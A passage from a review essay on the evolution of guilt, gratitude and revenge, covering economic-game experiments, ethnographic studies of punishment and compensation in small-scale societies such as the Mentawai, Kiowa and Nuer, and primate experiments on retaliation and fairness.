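The videos also confirm that guilt is hard to see. People who reported strong guilt were more likely to laugh and touch their ears, but viewers did not reliably rate partners as guiltier in the videos filmed during the bad news.

### Repair and retaliation in a shared house

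Guilt may prompt repair without sustaining cooperation. In *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, Skatova, Spence and colleagues (2017) asked 118 people to imagine sharing a house with three strangers. In each of ten rounds, each player privately chose to use between 5 and 20 units of electricity. Using more earned a player more money, but all four split the bill equally. Players then saw what the others had used and rated their own emotions. After ten rounds, they played again with a new group.

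People felt guilty when they had used more than the others and angry when they had used less. The table shows how often they acted on these feelings, by cutting their use when guilty or raising it when angry.

| How the player began | Guilty players who cut their use | Angry players who raised their use |
|---|---|---|
| With very low use | 71% | 63% |
| With moderate use | 59% | 68% |
| With very high use | 31% | 78% |

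The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the differences in repair were clear. Groups earned less when their members retaliated more and repaired less. So people who began selfishly hurt their groups mainly because guilt didn't make them stop.

Guilt had less effect than the study's title suggests. Average use rose from 12.6 units to 14.8 in the first ten rounds, and average guilt stayed near 2 on a seven-point scale. Guilt accounted for only about 4% of the effect that other people's restraint had on a player's next choice. Perhaps most players rarely felt guilty enough to change, or perhaps they adjusted their use because they thought that was fair, without feeling much.

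The harm done by anger also doesn't count much against the deterrence account, because angry players couldn't single out the person who had used too much. They could only use more themselves, which left everyone worse off, including those who had been careful. Earlier experiments on punishment suggest that retaliation works better when it is aimed at the offender.

Guilty people also sometimes compensate a victim with resources that would otherwise go to someone else. In experiments that Ilona de Hooge and colleagues reported in 2011, guilty people divided resources among themselves, the person they had wronged and an uninvolved third person. They gave more to the victim, but took it largely from the third person's share rather than their own. Most experiments on guilt involve only two people, so any generosity has to come from the guilty person. The result counts against the view that guilt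 serves the whole group. It fits the exchange account better, because satisfying the victim saves the relationship regardless of whose share the compensation comes from. But it also makes the apology a weaker signal, because such compensation doesn't show that the offender is willing to make a sacrifice.

### Letting people down

Economists have a more precise theory of what triggers guilt. In *Promises & Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2004) propose that people feel guilty when they think they have given someone less than that person expected. They call the wish to avoid this feeling "guilt aversion".

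One experiment tested this with a one-shot game between two players, A and B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A goes in, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling leaves B with $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. The die gives B an excuse, because A might get nothing even if B rolls.

Suppose B believes that A expects B to roll with probability q. If g measures how sensitive B is to guilt, then keeping the $14 is worth 14 − gq to B and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if gq is greater than 4. With g = 8, B rolls if B believes that A thinks rolling is more likely than not. A promise from B raises A's expectations. Because B knows this, B would feel worse about letting A down, which can make the promise worth keeping.

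When B promised to roll, both players cooperated more than twice as often, and successful partnerships were more than four times as common. Players who thought more was expected of them were also more likely to roll. If players rolled to repay kindness, we would expect the opposite, because going in is less of a favour when A expects to make money than when A expects to lose it.

But the link between beliefs and behaviour may have another explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a player who has already decided to roll may conclude that the first player expects it. In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues addressed this problem by asking first players what they expected and telling second players the answer. The second players' behaviour was then almost unrelated to what their partners expected.

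Later experiments suggest that Ellingsen's result does not settle the matter. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner found in 2015 that some people give more when a recipient expects more, while others give less, perhaps because they enjoy pleasantly surprising the recipient more than they dislike causing disappointment. These opposite responses can cancel out in an average. In 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found that people who had made a promise responded to how much the other person was relying on it.

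But expectations can't fully explain why people keep promises. In a 2008 experiment, Christoph Vanberg secretly gave some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner had often received a promise from someone else and expected as much as the old one, but players were less likely to keep another person's promise than their own. A trust game by Ismayilov and Potters showed that people even tend to keep promises that never reached the other player.

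This supports the commitment account. Guilt over breaking one's word binds a person even when the partner has died, forgotten the promise or never heard it, whereas guilt that depended only on disappointing someone would not. Guilt over disappointing someone fits the exchange account better, because disappointed partners are the ones who leave. People seem to feel both kinds of guilt, and the experiments don't show which came first.

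### Why would a victim forgive?

In a 2022 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Deem argued that earlier explanations, including Frank's, don't adequately account for the guilt people feel after an offence. Showing guilt benefits offenders only if others take them back, and others could just as easily ignore or exploit it. Ramsey and Deem propose that empathy solves this problem. Someone who shows guilt is in pain, and people who share a little of that pain become less angry and want to relieve it, for example by forgiving the offender. Since empathy is probably older than guilt, it could have made guilt advantageous as soon as guilt appeared.

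Frank's theory gives a partial answer. It holds that guilt deters cheating because people expect it to hurt, and people who kept cheating and felt nothing afterwards would stop expecting that. But the theory explains why cheats feel guilty better than why they confess, because a cheat who suffers in silence still keeps the gains.

The apology models also explain forgiveness without appealing to empathy. A partner who will cooperate for another 19 rounds is worth taking back, whether or not the victim feels sorry for them. But these models work best when many people already both apologise and forgive, so Ramsey and Deem's idea is most useful for explaining how this began. If people already softened towards anyone in distress, the first offenders to show guilt would have gained from it, and victims could have become more selective later. Batson and Ahmad's experiment shows that empathy can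 make people cooperate with a known defector, but it supports only part of this argument because the participants were not responding to remorse.

If people forgave based on distress alone, they would also forgive anyone who could fake it convincingly. Empathy may explain how guilt began to win forgiveness, but there must be another reason that fakers didn't exploit this until people stopped forgiving. For example, amends may have required too much sacrifice to be worth faking, or people may have been good at detecting false guilt.

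Another problem is that the argument may work better for shame than for guilt. Ramsey and Deem cite studies in which mock jurors were more lenient towards defendants who showed remorse. In some of these studies the defendants lowered their eyes, trembled or sobbed, which looks more like shame than guilt. Shame has a recognisable display, similar to the submissive behaviour of other primates, and children seem to experience it earlier than guilt. If shame already led people to forgive, it is unclear why guilt, which is also painful, evolved to have the same effect.

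Guilt may motivate people to repair harm, while shame may not. Hiding one's face in shame may calm a victim, but it doesn't replace what the victim lost. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the most widely used questionnaire describes guilt mainly as making amends and shame mainly as avoiding people. Children might also learn guilt by connecting their distress at another's pain with the knowledge that they caused it. Some small societies have no word for guilt, which fits this view, although people can feel things they have no word for.

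### Gratitude towards the wrong person

In December 2012, a customer at a drive-through in Winnipeg paid for the next customer's coffee. That customer did the same for the one behind, and the chain eventually included 228 people. This is surprising if gratitude evolved to make people return favours to those who had helped them, because these customers passed the favour on to someone else.

Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno produced a similar effect in the laboratory in 2006. They staged a computer failure that threatened to make participants repeat a tedious task, and an accomplice posing as another participant fixed the computer. Participants who had been helped later spent more time on a dull survey as a favour to the accomplice than those who had not, including some whom the experimenters had only put in a good mood. They also spent more time on it when a stranger asked, but not when the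 experimenters first reminded them who had fixed the computer. Gratitude seems to make people more helpful in general until they think about who helped them.

*Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2016) tested how long such generosity lasts. Its 131 participants played in chains, in groups of 17 or 19. Each person could keep some money or pass it to the next in line, who received double. In one version, players knew whether the person before them had given them anything. In the other, they knew whether the person they could help had helped someone else, so giving earned a player a good reputation. Each person made up to 45 decisions in each version.

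| What the player had just learned | Gave after learning of a gift | Gave after learning of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| How someone had treated the player | 42% | 42% |
| How the possible recipient had treated someone else | 71% | 47% |

Receiving a gift made players more likely to give to someone else only in their first two decisions. After that, the remaining giving came from people who were generous anyway. Giving based on reputation lasted throughout. Horita and colleagues didn't measure gratitude, and repeated small gifts of an experimenter's money may not inspire much of it. Still, the result suggests that helping strangers out of gratitude is a side effect, which fades when people find that it brings them nothing. Customers in long chains of giving each decide only once, so they don't have time to find this out.

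### Debts and relationships

Gratitude depends on why the giver helped and what the giver gave up, as well as on how much the person received. If gratitude served to settle debts, it would depend mainly on the amount received. In 1968, Abraham Tesser and colleagues gave people stories that varied the giver's intention, how much the giver gave up and the value of the gift. All three affected how grateful people said they would feel. In 2018, Hongbo Yu and colleagues reported that people whose partner had paid to reduce their pain felt more grateful when the partner had paid more and when they were spared more pain.

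The welfare tradeoff ratio explains Pruitt's finding that people repay a gift more generously when it was a bigger sacrifice. If Ann gives up 10 so that Bob can gain 20, she must value his welfare at least half as much as her own. If she gives up only 1 for the same 20, she could value it as little as one-twentieth as much. Bob's debt is the same in both cases, but in the first he learns much more about how much Ann values his welfare. On this account, gratitude is the counterpart of anger, which is stronger when an offender harms someone badly for a small gain.

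People also distinguish gratitude from indebtedness by what the giver expects. In a 2006 study by Philip Watkins and colleagues, people said they would feel more indebted but less grateful when a giver in a story expected more in return. A favour with conditions attached creates a debt, but suggests that the giver cares about the repayment. In a 2008 study, Sara Algoe, Jonathan Haidt and Shelly Gable followed new members of an American sorority during a week when older members gave them presents anonymously. New members who felt more grateful that week had better relationships with their benefactors a month later. Gratitude may have improved the relationships, or people who chose presents well may have been easier to like.

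An experiment can avoid that ambiguity by creating the gratitude. *Gratitude enhances widespread dynamic cooperation and inter-brain synchronization in females* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of women who had never met. In the gratitude group, each woman first received 3 of 10 yuan by chance. In the next round, her partner supposedly gave her 7, with a note saying that the partner had seen how little she got before. Women in a second group received the same sums from a computer, which made them happy but not grateful. Women in a neutral group got 5 yuan each time.

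All of them then played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's choices. Halfway through, the experimenters told each woman that her partner had defected three more times than she had. The table shows how often both women in a pair cooperated.

| Group | Whole game | After the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 46% | 43% |
| Joy | 33% | 26% |
| Neutral | 27% | 20% |

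Cooperation fell after the report in the joy and neutral groups, but not significantly in the gratitude group. Grateful women were apparently willing to overlook a modest imbalance, which is more like maintaining a friendship than insisting on equal exchange. The gratitude group also did better than the neutral group in the second half of a game where both players had to press a button at the same moment. Nobody could gain by cheating in that game, so repaying a favour doesn't explain the difference very well.

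The comparison with the joy group rules out a good mood as the explanation, but the women in the gratitude group may have cooperated because of what they had learned about their partner. Only they had any reason to think she was kind, and they also said they trusted her more. A woman who felt no gratitude might have cooperated just as much after reading the note, because she expected her partner to cooperate too. Li and colleagues also excluded five pairs in whom they had not produced the intended emotion, which makes the groups less comparable. The results may not apply to men, or to people who know each other well.

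Researchers could separate gratitude from trust by having a helper leave after the favour. Some recipients could repay a helper who is about to emigrate, and others a helper who is staying. If gratitude serves to return favours, both groups should repay about equally. If it serves to build relationships, people should do more for the helper who is staying, and should keep doing favours after repaying the first. Either result would be compatible with Trivers's view that gratitude supports exchange, but the commitment account could more easily explain continued warmth towards the departing helper after the favour has been repaid.

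## Revenge and compensation in small-scale societies and other primates

Most people in the experiments on guilt, gratitude and revenge knew they could walk away from each other when the session ended. In a small village, someone who steals a pig may need the owner's help to build a house next year. Records of real offences can therefore show what laboratory games can't: who punishes the thief, on whose behalf, and whether thief and owner cooperate afterwards. If the theory of strong reciprocity is right, people who were not harmed by the theft should often punish the thief at a loss to themselves. The exchange and deterrence accounts imply that the owner will do most of the punishing, perhaps with help from relatives, and stop once the thief seems likely to behave better.

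Such records show what anger and guilt lead to when people depend on those they quarrel with and can't easily call the police. They can't show directly how these emotions evolved, because people invent customs and copy them from their neighbours.

### Punishment that ends a quarrel

Among the Yolngu of Australia, a killing between clans sometimes led to a ceremony in a clearing. The dead person's clan threw headless spears at the killer's relatives, then spears with heads at the killer. Finally, the killer's group danced up to the dead person's clan, and a member of that clan speared the killer through the thighs.

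Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, use this example to introduce their relation-restoration hypothesis. They propose that communities develop and keep such customs because they help offender and victim cooperate again and prevent a feud. A victim of theft has lost property and has reason to expect another theft. Compensation makes up for the loss, and a further penalty gives the victim some assurance that the offender won't steal again. But if the penalty is too harsh, the offender has little reason to continue the relationship and may retaliate.

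Suppose Bob has eaten Ann's pig, which was worth 10. Ann will forgive him if he pays 20, half to replace the pig and half to convince her that he won't do it again. If dealing with her in future is worth 15 to Bob, and he would lose another 12 in a feud with her family, he will pay up to 27. So any payment between 20 and 27 settles the matter, but he would rather fight than pay 40. If Ann lives far away, so that future dealings are worth only 3 to Bob and he would lose only 6 in a feud, he will pay at most 9, and they won't reach a settlement. P. P. Howell, a colonial official who wrote about the law of the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, noticed this pattern. The more distant the relationship, the more compensation the offender owed and the less likely the victim was to get it.

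Theories in which punishment enforces a group's norms require only that offenders end up worse off for offending. They don't explain why victims would receive compensation, or why offenders related to the victim would be treated leniently. The relation-restoration hypothesis predicts both. Relatives already have a stake in each other's welfare, so they have reason to go on cooperating even without compensation. The hypothesis also predicts that uninvolved people will mostly try to make peace. Both kinds of theory can explain why penalties are proportionate to the offence, as Fitouchi and Singh acknowledge.

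They tested the hypothesis on the Nuer, the Mentawai of Indonesia and the Kiowa, who hunted bison on the American Great Plains.

| | Kiowa | Mentawai | Nuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 91 offences, from interviews with elders in 1935 | 302 offences, from interviews in 2017 | Accounts by an anthropologist and a colonial official |
| Punishment by uninvolved people | 8 offences, including 2 met only with threats | None | Only of people suspected of evil magic |
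| Peacemaking by uninvolved people | 34 offences | Common, since about half of disputes had a mediator, usually from another clan | A mediator known as the leopard-skin chief |
| Compensation | After 23 offences | The usual response | The preferred response |
| Offences between relatives | More often had no consequences | Less often led to a payment | Required fewer cattle |

The clearest evidence of when uninvolved people punish comes from the Kiowa. They punished or credibly threatened to punish 7 of the 22 offences that endangered the whole tribe, such as treason or disturbing a bison hunt, but only 1 of the 69 private ones, such as adultery. Half of these eight cases involved band leaders or military societies whose job was to keep order. Uninvolved people tried to make peace in 74% of the disputes in which revenge led to a fight and in 26% of the others.

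Contrary to one prediction, Kiowa victims and their allies simply harmed the offender or withdrew benefits after 46% of offences, while victims received compensation after only 25%. The Kiowa elders were recalling life before 1875, when the Kiowa moved to a reservation. The Mentawai interviewed in 2017 lived under a state that suppresses violence, which may be one reason they relied so heavily on compensation.

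Singh had collected the Mentawai cases for a 2022 study with Zachary Garfield. People described 444 offences, and the researchers considered 302 reliable enough to analyse. No uninvolved person punished the offender directly in any of the 302. Fitouchi and Singh later found one possible example among the excluded cases, in which a man killed a neighbour's large pig after it burst into the village. But he was probably trying to protect people from the pig, and its owner retaliated by killing one of the man's pigs.

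Mentawai victims usually demand a payment called *tulou*. According to a local saying, it should be twice the value of what the victim lost, half as replacement and half as penalty. At that rate, theft is unprofitable only if the thief expects to pay more than half the time, so *tulou* may repair relationships better than it deters theft. Actual payments followed the rule loosely. In the 42 cases with enough information, the value of the lost property explained only about 27% of the variation in payments.

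Some disputes show how much victims thought about their relationship with the offender. One man suspected that his great-uncle had stolen his pig and sold it back to him. He asked only for a replacement, and gave up even that when the great-uncle denied the theft, because they were the only two members of their clan in the community. Another man asked for a cooking wok worth about a million rupiah after someone cut his rattan palm. He got a coconut tree worth a tenth as much, and concluded that the offender didn't want his friendship.

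Overall, about 17% of offences led to no payment. Payments were less common within clans than between them, as the hypothesis predicts, but this may be because people are reluctant to demand payment from relatives. The evidence is therefore stronger for the view that punishment often repairs relationships than for a particular explanation of why relatives pay less often.

### Paying for someone else's offence

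Uninvolved people can also help settle a dispute by paying part of the compensation. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) analysed 333 cases heard by village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea between 2008 and 2019. The cases concerned marriage, property, land and assault. In 46% of them, somebody had first responded with violence. The magistrates, mostly respected local men, heard both sides outdoors and usually ordered compensation. They never called the police or recommended jail.

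In one case, a woman wanted to divorce her young husband, who drank and neglected his family. A leader in the crowd said that he too had lost his father early, and put down 160 kina to compensate the wife and give the husband another chance. Onlookers contributed money on the spot in about 6% of cases and ridiculed or cursed the parties in about 11%.

Wiessner followed up 42 cases and found that, with later help, victims in 27 of them received more than the court had ordered. Distant relatives and people outside the family made up 39% of the major helpers. Some helpers wanted to repay past help or improve their reputation, and others wanted to live in a peaceful community. Offenders who were stingy or kept causing trouble found fewer people willing to help. This fits the exchange account well, because people can withdraw future help without risking a fight.

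Both sides were content with the court hearing in only 56% of cases, but supporters could adjust the payment afterwards. Wiessner's analysis leaves out murder and war, for which revenge may matter most, so it doesn't show that the Enga settle their worst conflicts in the same way.

### Warriors who run away

The evidence for norm enforcement is stronger when a whole group depends on people taking risks. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 recent raids by the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa. A raid involved several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor people who dealt with each other every day. Some deserted or hung back, and the community punished them, sometimes with collective beatings. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew recruited participants from among herders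 visiting a town, because the surrounding settlements were too exposed to raids.

The Turkana have no central government that could force men to fight. Punishing a coward together is safer than confronting him alone. In later work, Mathew found that Turkana also disapprove of people who fail to punish cowards, which would help with the second-order problem of people leaving punishment to others.

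Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard objected in 2011 that self-interest might explain why warriors punish deserters. A deserter leaves his companions in more danger, so those who punish him for breaking a norm are also his victims. The same is true of punishers in public goods games. A better test of norm enforcement would be whether men who had stayed at home and lost nothing joined in the beating.

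The Turkana and Mentawai findings are compatible, because the Turkana study concerns shared defence and the Mentawai study mainly concerns theft, adultery and other private wrongs. The Kiowa responded differently to public and private offences, which suggests that a single society can use punishment to enforce public duties and compensation to settle private disputes.

### Why the counts disagree

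The different kinds of offence don't explain the whole disagreement. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (2026), found third-party punishment in about 94% of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies, but punishment by victims in about 67%. Garfield also co-wrote the Mentawai study with Singh, so the two results don't simply reflect rival research groups.

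Part of the difference comes from how researchers classify relatives. Singh and Garfield treated a victim's close relatives as aggrieved parties, because an offence against one member of a clan harms the others. Garfield and colleagues counted anyone other than the victim as a third party, including a brother avenging a murder. Among the Kiowa, victims punished 27 offences, their relatives 15 and other people 8. If relatives count as third parties, third-party punishment rises from 8 cases to 23, almost as many as victims punished themselves.

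This choice of definition matters especially for murder, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Under the broader definition, all revenge for a murder is third-party punishment, even if the avengers are only protecting their own family.

Definitions of punishment also differ. Garfield and colleagues counted any loss imposed on someone for an offence, from execution and fines to ridicule and exclusion. By that definition, an Enga magistrate who orders compensation is punishing the offender, and so is an onlooker who mocks an adulterer. Wiessner treats the magistrate's order as a way of repairing the relationship. Both descriptions could be true, since a payment that satisfies the victim is still a loss to the offender.

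The 94% also measures something different from the Mentawai figure. Garfield and colleagues counted a society if at least two passages in its ethnographies described third-party punishment and two coders agreed on each, which shows that the practice existed but not how often people used it. If uninvolved people punished one offence in ten, a society with 20 independent passages, each describing the response to one offence, would have a 61% chance of counting. With 50 passages, the chance would be 97%. The Kiowa, with 8 cases, would easily count, even though uninvolved people ignored most offences or tried to make peace.

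Finally, Garfield and colleagues found their passages by searching an ethnographic database for 13 subject codes, including offences against the state, social control and the execution of justice, so the passages were not a random sample of everyday quarrels. About 37% of the passages they coded described third-party punishment and 3% described punishment by victims. Ethnographers are also more likely to see and record a public beating than a wife's refusal to speak to her husband, and they rarely mention a neighbour who does nothing.

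Third-party punishment does occur, despite these problems. In an early breakdown of 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the wider community, 27% described punishment outside formal institutions, such as ridicule and exclusion in a Mbuti camp in central Africa. Another 38% described punishment by courts, officials or similar institutions, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Punishment on behalf of the community was more common, and punishment by victims less common, in societies with more specialised occupations and political offices.

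Even so, the results provide limited support for strong reciprocity. Garfield and colleagues point out that communities usually authorised the punishment together, whereas the theory predicts that individuals will punish on their own initiative. A salaried official, or an elder who gains respect by enforcing a rule, may lose nothing overall. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow a representative sample of offences, record when nobody responds, distinguish relatives from unrelated people, and measure what each punisher gains or loses.

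### Did revenge benefit the avengers?

Mediators are useful because retaliation often fails to end a dispute. Howell wrote of the Nuer that "a life for a life rarely led to permanent peace". Among the Kiowa, revenge led to a fight in 23 of the 88 cases with enough information. These records show that a victim who retaliates takes a substantial risk, but they can't show how many offences fear of revenge prevented.

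*Punishment* (2019), by Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary, suggests one reason for such escalation. People are less likely to cooperate after punishment if they think the punisher is trying to dominate them, because giving in may make them look easy to push around. Mediators can protect both sides from this loss of face. When Kiowa enemies smoked a peace pipe together, nobody had to decide who was right. The Nuer leopard-skin chief threatened to curse a dead man's relatives if they refused compensation, which let them accept cattle while appearing to want revenge.

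Napoleon Chagnon made the best-known case for the reproductive benefits of violence in a 1988 article that compared 137 Yanomamo men who had taken part in a killing with 243 who had not. In the same article, he reported that a young man who had visited a town in Venezuela told him of asking the governor for laws and police, so that the Yanomamo would no longer have to fight wars of revenge.

| Age | Average children of men who had killed | Average children of other men |
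|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 25–30 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 31–40 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Over 40 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| All ages | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The killers had three times as many children overall, but much of that difference was due to age. More than half of them were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. If the other men had been as old as the killers, they would have averaged about 3 children, and the killers would have had about 1.6 times as many.

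The comparison also left out men who had died. If killing provoked revenge, some of the most violent men may have died young. The remaining advantage would disappear if about 39% of killers had died without children and the other men had faced no similar risk. Chagnon's critics pointed out that many killers were headmen, who may have had more wives for other reasons.

Killing is also not the same as vengefulness. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that 60% of Chagnon's 137 killers had taken part in only one killing, while one man had taken part in 16. A man might join a single raid under pressure from his relatives without being especially quick to seek revenge.

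Among the Waorani, the more aggressive warriors left fewer surviving children. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain the difference from the Yanomamo. Yanomamo feuds had quieter periods in which a successful warrior could raise a family, whereas Waorani raids left less time to recover. The two Waorani men who led or provoked most of the raids eventually died in revenge attacks, though their reputations may have frightened off other enemies for years.

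Raiding can also bring benefits unrelated to revenge. Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham reported in 2015 that among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia, elders who had often gone on raids had more wives and children. Raiders brought home livestock, which families use to pay for marriages. This correlation could therefore arise even if men raided for cattle rather than revenge.

Together, these studies count against any general rule that avengers have more children, or fewer. A fairer test of the deterrence account would take men who had lost a relative to violence and compare those who took revenge with those who accepted compensation or did nothing. It would include men who died and count later attacks on all the men's families, because a man's revenge could protect his brothers' children even if it led to his own death.

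### What other primates do

Chimpanzees retaliate too. In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave captive chimpanzees a rope that would collapse a table and put the food on it out of reach. The chimpanzees were much more likely to pull the rope if another chimpanzee had stolen the food from them than if an experimenter had given it to the other chimpanzee. Having less than another chimpanzee was not enough to provoke retaliation. People likewise get angrier when harm is deliberate, but for retaliation to work as a deterrent, thieves would also have to steal less afterwards.

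Chimpanzees seem less willing to punish on behalf of others. In a 2012 experiment by Katrin Riedl and colleagues, dominant chimpanzees retaliated when another chimpanzee stole their food, but not when it stole from a third, even if the victim was a relative. High-ranking chimpanzees sometimes break up fights without taking sides, so third-party peacemaking may be older than third-party punishment.

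In 2007, Jensen, Call and Tomasello also tested chimpanzees with a form of the ultimatum game. A proposer chose between two ways of dividing ten raisins, and the responder could accept by pulling the food within reach or refuse by doing nothing. Responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, even two raisins when the proposer could have offered five. People, by contrast, reject unfair offers more often when the proposer could have made a fairer one.

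Critics wondered whether the chimpanzees had understood the apparatus, or could resist food in front of them. In 2013, Darby Proctor and colleagues used a simpler method in which chimpanzees exchanged tokens for food. Proposers chose equal splits more often when they needed their partner's agreement. But no responder refused an offer, so Jensen and colleagues replied that the experiment gave no evidence that chimpanzees reject unfairness.

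A 2012 experiment by Ingrid Kaiser and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees and bonobos would refuse food from a proposer who had stolen from them. Proposers took food from the responder's share, yet responders still accepted whatever was left. In the rope experiment, the victims had already lost the food, so they could retaliate with little more than a pull on the rope. Chimpanzees may therefore feel something like anger at a thief but be unwilling to give up food to punish one.

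Monkeys have provided the most famous evidence of a sense of fairness. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported in 2003 that capuchins often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. Other researchers argued that the monkeys were disappointed because they had seen a grape and hoped for one. A 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues found no clear evidence that animals in such experiments object to inequality itself. When a capuchin refuses cucumber, its partner still keeps the grape, so the refusal is more like private rejection in the impunity game than punishment.

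The urge to make peace is older than the evidence on fairness suggests. De Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported in 1979 that chimpanzees often kissed or embraced soon after a fight. In 1993, Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer trained pairs of long-tailed macaques to obtain food that neither could get alone. The pairs then reconciled after conflicts about three times as often as before. This is good evidence that monkeys reconcile more readily with useful partners, which they could do without understanding apologies or keeping a record of favours.

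Anger at personal mistreatment and a readiness to make up with a useful partner are therefore probably not unique to humans. There is weaker evidence that other primates feel indignation at unfair offers, get angry enough to punish on behalf of strangers, or compensate victims out of guilt. Captive animals sharing raisins may not show all they can do, but nothing in these experiments resembles a *tulou* payment. To agree on one, people have to discuss what happened, judge whether it was deliberate, compare the value of goods such as pigs and cooking pots, and trust that the quarrel will end once the offender has paid.
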